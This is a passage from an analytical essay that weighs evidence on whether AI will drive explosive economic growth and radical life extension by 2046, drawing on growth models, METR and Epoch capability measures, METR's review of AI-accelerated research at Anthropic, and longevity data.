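Even in the fast version, growth takes about forty years to explode, because each remaining human task holds back the rest until machines can do it. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this timetable for automation is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is largely about when AI will do the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their timetable on past automation, but earlier machines could not learn a new job from instructions. If one kind of AI, with suitable robots, could learn nearly all jobs, the remaining tasks might be automated together instead of one by one.

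Jones and Tonetti's evidence about the past is also less solid than it looks from their equations. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation actually went half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also describe the draft as preliminary.

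In the model, the split of income between workers and owners of capital also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If some essential tasks still need people, their labor becomes the scarce input and wages eventually make up nearly all income, which could make workers rich. If machines can do every task, all income goes to the owners of capital. The model doesn't show whether everyone could qualify for the jobs that remained.

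Weak links may not delay AI's dangers as they delay its economic benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made most people much richer.

### How low the low estimates are

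The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize that year. He roughly estimated that AI of the kind then available could affect about 20% of work, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Multiplying this share by an estimated saving of about 15% on those tasks gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

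Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Over a decade, that would leave incomes roughly 7% higher than otherwise. This would be a valuable gain, comparable to a good period during the spread of computers, but it would not be a singularity.

Both estimates cover only a decade and mostly concern AI that helps with existing work. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues compared published scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They found that low estimates were based only on recent models such as GPT-4 (2023), while high estimates were based on the assumption that AGI, AI able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, would arrive and improve itself. Acemoglu's arithmetic is a reasonable way to value a tool that does 5% of the work slightly more cheaply.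 It can't show what would happen if AI did most of the work, because the share of work that AI can do is one of its inputs.

O'Neill and colleagues think economists and AI researchers disagree largely because most economists don't expect AGI. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jones and Tonetti allow for very capable AI and still project slow growth for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. The two explanations overlap, because AI that could do everything would leave no weak links except scarce resources and people's wishes. For example, customers might insist on a human nurse, or voters on a human judge.

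### Signs of an approaching economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was already showing signs of a singularity. He reasoned that if computing could replace other inputs easily enough, several trends would appear well before growth exploded. Productivity growth would accelerate. Capital would take a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of capital. Consumers would shift spending towards goods that depended heavily on computing.

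Most of the tests came out against a singularity, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital had both risen, but so gradually that Nordhaus did not expect the economy to cross the threshold before about 2100. Jones and Tonetti's later figures for American business put capital's share at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%. Causes other than automation, such as less competition between firms, could also have raised capital's share.

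The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about 2046, because their data come from before the recent advances in AI. In theory, warning signs could also appear late. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy whose growth will eventually explode looks the same for 75 years as one whose growth will eventually fall.

The Australian economist John Quiggin approaches the question through demand. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he observed that computing had improved enormously while transport had not. The book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, yet anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

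The original *Singularity draft review* (2005) considered what a thousandfold improvement in computers over twenty years would do. Computers might do mostly the same things for almost nothing, and computing would then shrink as a share of the economy and add less and less to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would improve as fast as computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where around 1990 technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%. If enough of the economy followed, growth would be extraordinary for at least a few years.

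How falling computing prices affect growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more of it people buy as its price falls. Total spending on computing rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only a value very close to 1 would keep growth at its familiar rate.

Over a single generation, it matters little whether the elasticity is slightly above or slightly below 1. If the price of computing falls a thousandfold, spending on it doubles with an elasticity of 1.1 and halves with an elasticity of 0.9. In neither case would a sector that makes up a few percent of the economy come to dominate it. An elasticity of 1.5 would multiply spending 32-fold, so computing would take up most of the economy well before the price had fallen that far. Quiggin now says that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades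 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

In November, Quiggin applied the argument to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). The price of AI output is falling fast and use is rising fast, but the companies building data centres need total revenue to rise too. If AI transforms only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, he expects most of that investment to be lost and the building boom to stop. He finds this slightly more plausible than superintelligent agents taking over the economy, but says no one can be sure.

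Demand therefore also affects how fast AI improves. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. If customers don't pay for the present systems, investors are less likely to pay for the next. But past demand for computing is an uncertain guide to demand for AI, because people used computers alongside human workers. AI that could replace those workers would compete for the whole wage bill, which is many times larger than spending on software.

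### How long firms take to change

Even a technology that every firm wants can take decades to change production. The economic historian Paul David studied how American factories adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts connected each machine to the shaft. Early adopters replaced the engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. That required new factories, new habits and managers who understood the new layout.

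Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) puts the end of the transition in the 1940s, some sixty years after it began. Computers followed a similar course. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, and the faster growth faded after roughly ten years.

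Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern because people and organisations still have to adapt, and they expect it to spread most slowly where errors can kill. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It was accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in hospitals. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to try the next system on a small scale first, and AI can't shorten the months it takes to see how patients fare.

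There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Anyone with a phone or computer can already use it, people can give it instructions in ordinary language, and a developer can improve it for every customer overnight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would soon work as a "drop-in remote worker", which would join a company as a new employee does, read its documents and use its existing software. A firm wouldn't have to redesign itself around such a worker, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories for electricity.

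This argument is strongest for office work, where Jones and Tonetti's formula gives limited gains unless the rest of the economy also changes. Robots, power lines and buildings take years to produce and need permission. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI would finish spreading in the early 2050s if it spread twice as fast as electricity did in factories, and in about 2042 if it spread three times as fast. But AI that could do nearly all work doesn't exist yet, and if it arrived in 2035, firms would have only eleven years to adopt it before 2046.

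New companies could shorten the delay, because they can organise around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This works well in software or advertising, where a start-up needs little more than computers. It works less well for hospitals, railways and electricity grids, which people depend on every day and competitors can't easily duplicate.

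## Measurements of AI progress and its speed-up so far

Estimates of how soon AI could do most work depend on how capable it is now and how fast it is improving, and both are hard to measure because tests quickly become too easy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems learn to ace almost every new test soon after it appears, and that their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. High scores can also mislead. By 2018, language models beat people at one reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Two newer measures put easy and hard tests on a single scale, so one trend line can cover many years.

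### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that each take a person between one and 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

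METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system completes 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 50% of those that take two hours. Its 50% horizon is then two hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about half an hour, and the system would complete 10% of sixteen-hour tasks.

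| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from a METR table from January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

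Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The January table shows it doubling every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months. These differences greatly affect a forecast, because doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, doubling every four months by 8, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

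METR can no longer measure the best models well, and it calls horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite take people more than eight hours, so a few results can change an estimate greatly. For example, a system that completed ten out of twenty sixteen-hour tasks would have a horizon of sixteen hours. If it completed twelve, a curve as steep as the one in the earlier example would put its horizon at over 23 hours. Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

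In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox accepts that the margins of error are growing but argues that the trend matters more than whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That was a fair defence while the errors were small. But whether the trend has changed since 2025 depends on the latest models, whose horizons METR can't measure precisely.

A sixteen-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for two days. The tasks are well specified and mostly scored automatically, whereas in an ordinary job someone has to work out what the task is. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so they took longer than someone who already knew the code. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate unless mistakes were easy to spot. The horizon's growth rate may apply more widely than its length. When METR analysed nine other tests, in areas including mathematics,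 robotics and self-driving, it found rates of improvement broadly similar to its original seven-month doubling.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human timings. Epoch AI gathers scores from dozens of tests and assumes that each model has one overall capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability C equals the test's difficulty D should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, by using other models that took tests from both sets, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

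Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The units are arbitrary, so the scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4, and "twice as fast" only means twice as many points a year. Chalmers warned that the same progress in chess ratings can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and his warning applies here.

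The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes are real by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. This is accelerating change but not an intelligence explosion, because human researchers came up with the method.

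From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose 17 points in thirteen months, hardly faster than the trend since 2024. So up to September 2026 the best public models, taken together, showed little sign of a second acceleration. Claude Mythos looked ahead of the trend on programming tasks, though, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists four possible explanations, which public scores can't separate. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. That would bring later progress forward without making it faster. Or AI might have begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

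### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR then examined private data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal test scores, computing budgets, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

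METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have spent part of the year catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

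The result also depends heavily on a few models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

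Ord still thinks the jump explains much of the result. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Ord estimates that the underlying rate of progress is 1.4 times the old one. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, but 5 of those points came from the bigger run, the underlying rise would be 14 points. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right, because computing power can grow at the same average rate even if one large increase falls within the year METR measured.

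The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, but that Anthropic let it publish only the scores. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reasons may well be good, but outsiders still can't assess the missing evidence. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried a partial check with public data, expecting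 to cast doubt on the result, but the check convinced him that it was right.

The 80% figure is the least certain part. METR argues for it partly by elimination. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR his colleagues found promising directions by having Claude try ten ideas and seeing what worked. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

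METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it has little confidence in the finding. Several forecasters nevertheless brought forward their predicted dates for superhuman AI after the report.

### Whether Anthropic had already passed its own threshold

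Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and has promised stronger security and monitoring by that point. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

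In September Anthropic said that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's central estimates are close to this position. They put progress at twice its earlier pace and attribute 80% of the increase to AI, which means that AI alone raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. With the same 80% share, METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its planned share offering that AI's contribution has reached a sustained doubling, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

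The evidence is good enough to show that AI now helps Anthropic build AI faster, and I would be surprised if later research found no effect.

It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because one year of data is hardly enough to distinguish a pace that doubled once from one that keeps rising. METR thinks some growth rates may have risen again recently.

### What companies and their staff report

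Using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, 15% per index point, only if the newer model were no more than about five points ahead of Mythos 5.

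METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. There is also a large gap between a twelvefold gain for each person and a twofold gain for the company. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or most of the extra effort goes into duplicated work, less valuable projects or waiting for experiments.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved too much for the trial to show how useful they are now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but METR doubts that figure too. The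 Decoder describes an experiment that would settle the matter, in which the same researchers work with and without AI, but notes that it is hard to organise.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Claude's share of the work is not the same as its share of the progress. Even if the work Claude leads took no human time, the staff could do only a third more of everything else. The rise in six months is more striking than the level, provided the ratings used the same standard in both months.

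Evidence from OpenAI suggests less of a speed-up. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted its models' results on real research tasks as flat, although their scores on standard tests kept rising. That supports the suspicion that tests with easily checked answers exaggerate progress. It is also a reason not to assume that every laboratory has doubled its pace, though it doesn't refute METR, which studied another company and had access to newer models.

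### Mathematics and the laboratory

Outside AI research, the clearest scientific gains are in mathematics. Rodriguez mentions a problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped settle it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which was also behind its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The question about those equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

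Some of these results are better supported than others. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. A successful check leaves little doubt about the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant and judge whether the result matters. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication to see whether experts accept a solution, so it can't confirm any claim from September 2026 before late 2028.

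Mathematics also shows that tests can understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematical tests have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to produce research results. But proofs don't require experiments, equipment or patients, so one would expect AI to speed up mathematics before other sciences, which makes it a poor guide to how quickly biology will follow.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core steps, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so AI may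 have provided a modest benefit that the trial could have missed because so few people finished. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so it can't show how much current AI helps experienced scientists.

### Software and firms

If AI were already speeding up the economy, the effect should appear early in software, because programmers adopted AI first and can distribute a new product at almost no cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Weak-link models predict this gap, because writing code became much faster while deciding what to build, testing it and finding users did not. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, though, because they don't count programs that firms write for their own use or improvements to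 products people already have.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census Bureau's survey. Large companies are further ahead. In a McKinsey survey that month, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

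If AI use keeps growing at the Census survey's pace of six percentage points a year, four-fifths of American firms would use it by about 2036. New technologies often spread faster midway than at the start, so firms could reach that level sooner. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, but the economic models depend on the second kind of change.

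## Evidence from medicine and neuroscience on changing bodies and minds

The boldest part of the singularity claim is that AI will soon change people's bodies and brains, as well as the way they do their jobs. Biology is a hard test of this claim because cells grow, patients recover and people age at speeds that faster computers don't change.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for fast change is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who trained as a biophysicist. He argued that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of "powerful AI" coming into existence. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As well as analysing data, it would run whole research programmes, giving instructions to laboratory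 robots and human technicians.

Amodei thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and the discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue those at the same time.

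He agrees with the sceptics on many points and doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year. Experiments on cells take days or weeks, those on animals take months, and many have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last. Biological data are noisy, living systems are complicated, and laws that protect people in trials also slow research.

His CRISPR example also shows how long it can take to turn a discovery into a treatment. Researchers demonstrated in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Cleverer scientists might have saved much of the 25 years before 2012, but most of the next eleven were spent on development and testing. Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger, because the value of CRISPR is obvious now, but in 1995 it was one of thousands of curiosities, most of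 which led nowhere.

Amodei expects the compressed century to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls the doubling of lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. This is the weakest step in the essay because, as he acknowledges, much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, and rich countries have few of those left to prevent. Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% are better evidence, though rats live only about three years and a drug may do less for a species that already lives much longer.

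Amodei has repeated the forecast since. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030* reports that at Davos in 2025 he expected AI to be better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off.

He could be wrong about that date and still meet a 2046 deadline. If powerful AI arrived in 2034, ten years of compressed progress would end in 2044. He could also be wrong about the speed-up, since even a threefold acceleration from 2030 would bring 48 years' worth of progress by 2046. Whether that would transform human life depends on what half a century of ordinary medical progress would achieve, and the recent record on ageing is discouraging.

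### Escape velocity in numbers

The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea of longevity escape velocity. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a radio debate between Leon Kass, the bioethicist whose fears appear in Garreau's Hell scenario, and the Harvard biologist David Sinclair. Sinclair had said that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead much further, and de Grey, who wanted much longer lives, agreed with him. An extra 30% would give the first people treated about twenty more years, during which researchers could develop a better treatment.

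Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years. At escape velocity, a woman who turns 60 next year can expect at least 26. Each passing year uses up one year of remaining life, and medical progress restores some of it. If progress restores nothing, the first woman has 25 years left. If it restores 0.2 years every year, she has about 31. At 0.5 she has 50, and at 0.9 she has 250. At 1 there is no limit in the model, though accidents would still limit her life. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when progress restores very close to a full year every year.

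Actual progress is far below the twelve months of added life expectancy per year needed for longevity escape velocity. In Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest lives, life expectancy at birth rose by 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 0.22 years per year. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that the yearly gain has since dropped below 0.2 years almost everywhere. Griffin's *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026) reports that Sinclair's own estimate is slightly higher, at about three months a year. All these figures overstate the gain for a 60-year-old, because they include deaths avoided at younger ages.

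The figures for 1990 to 2019 come from a study in *Nature Aging* by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, which University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes. They also studied the United States, and asked whether life expectancy had been rising as fast as believers in radical life extension had predicted. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives their threshold for radical extension as about 0.3 years per year. That is less than a third of escape velocity, but even gains that fast have become rare.

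Olshansky argues that each further year of life expectancy is harder to gain than the last. Most deaths in rich countries now occur in old age, and someone who survives a heart attack at 85 will probably die of something else within a few years. Death rates above age 65 fell by 30.2% over the period he studied. According to Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024), another fall of that size would add only 2.5 years to life expectancy.

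An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so it rises by about 9% with each year of age. To reach escape velocity, medicine would have to cancel that rise by cutting the death rate at every age by about 8% every year. A fall of 30.2% over 29 years is about 1.2% a year, so progress against the diseases of old age would have to become nearly seven times as fast.

Olshansky and colleagues concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports their estimates for children born in 2019. In Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, they expect 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys to reach 100, compared with 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys in the United States.

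A later study, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), also found a slowdown when it followed people by year of birth, using six forecasting methods on 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already in the past for these groups, so that part doesn't depend on future medicine. When Andrade and colleagues assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the gains were still smaller than for people born between 1900 and 1938.

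Experts have announced limits to life expectancy too early before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recalls that in the 1960s many thought death rates could hardly fall further, since medicine had already beaten most infectious diseases. Then treatment and prevention of heart disease improved greatly, and life expectancy rose again. It is still rising in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. Olshansky's forecasting record is fair, though. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he and his co-authors recall forecasting in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85, when many others expected most children to reach 100.

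His conclusion, as quoted in Farrelly (2024), *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, is that radical extension is implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". The data cover thirty years in which doctors treated diseases one at a time and nobody had a treatment for ageing itself. They are strong evidence that better versions of present medicine won't reach longevity escape velocity, but they provide little evidence about what a new kind of treatment could do.

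### Making old cells young

Partial reprogramming is the new approach that has attracted the most attention. Every cell carries the same DNA, and chemical marks on the DNA help to determine which genes the cell uses. Sinclair thinks ageing is largely the loss of these marks, so that a nerve cell gradually stops working like a young nerve cell. In 2006 the researcher Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell all the way back into a stem cell. Doing this inside the body would be dangerous, because the cell would lose its function and could form a tumour. Sinclair's laboratory left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and switched on the other three for a short time. In 2020 his team and collaborators reported that this had reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

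Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced in June that it had treated the first human patient. Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first* that doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into the eye. The genes switch on when the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and switch off when the patient stops. The trial can enroll up to 12 people with glaucoma.

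In October, Life Biosciences reported on the first three patients after 56 days. None had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two did better on a standard visual field test. In at least 28% of the places tested, they could detect lights more than 4 decibels fainter than before (about two-fifths as bright or less).

This is encouraging but very weak evidence of a benefit. There was no comparison group, the patients knew they were getting the treatment, and scores on this test vary from day to day and often improve with practice. The company also didn't report any measurement of the cells' age, so it's too early to say whether they were rejuvenated, as the title of *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) suggests.

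Ageing affects every organ, and reaching all of them is much harder than injecting one eye. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", and he considers the eye a sensible place to start because mistakes there are unlikely to kill. Sinclair is also working on a pill, SL-100, that might reach the whole body. Griffin reports that in mice bred to age very fast, it raised average lifespan by 25%, but the 15.4% rise in median lifespan could have been due to chance. The study is small, unfinished and unpublished. Another Harvard group found that a similar mix of chemicals either had no effect on mice or poisoned them.

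### How many rounds of treatment fit before 2046

AI has already shortened the search for new drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a deadly scarring of the lungs and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes several years to reach. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and after more than three years of human testing the drug still needed a larger trial.

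AI doesn't yet seem to make drugs much more likely to work. It is easier to design a molecule that the body tolerates than to know which molecule would cure the disease. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than usual. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients. That is close to the historical average, though only ten or so molecules had got that far.

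Suppose AI cuts discovery from four and a half years to six months, trials and approval still take eight years, and each generation of treatment builds on the results of the one before. The table shows how many complete generations would reach patients by the start of 2046, depending on when the faster discovery begins.

| Discovery | Trials and approval | Starting in 2027 | Starting in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
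| 4.5 years | 8 years | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 8 years | 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 years | 4 | 3 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 12 | 9 |

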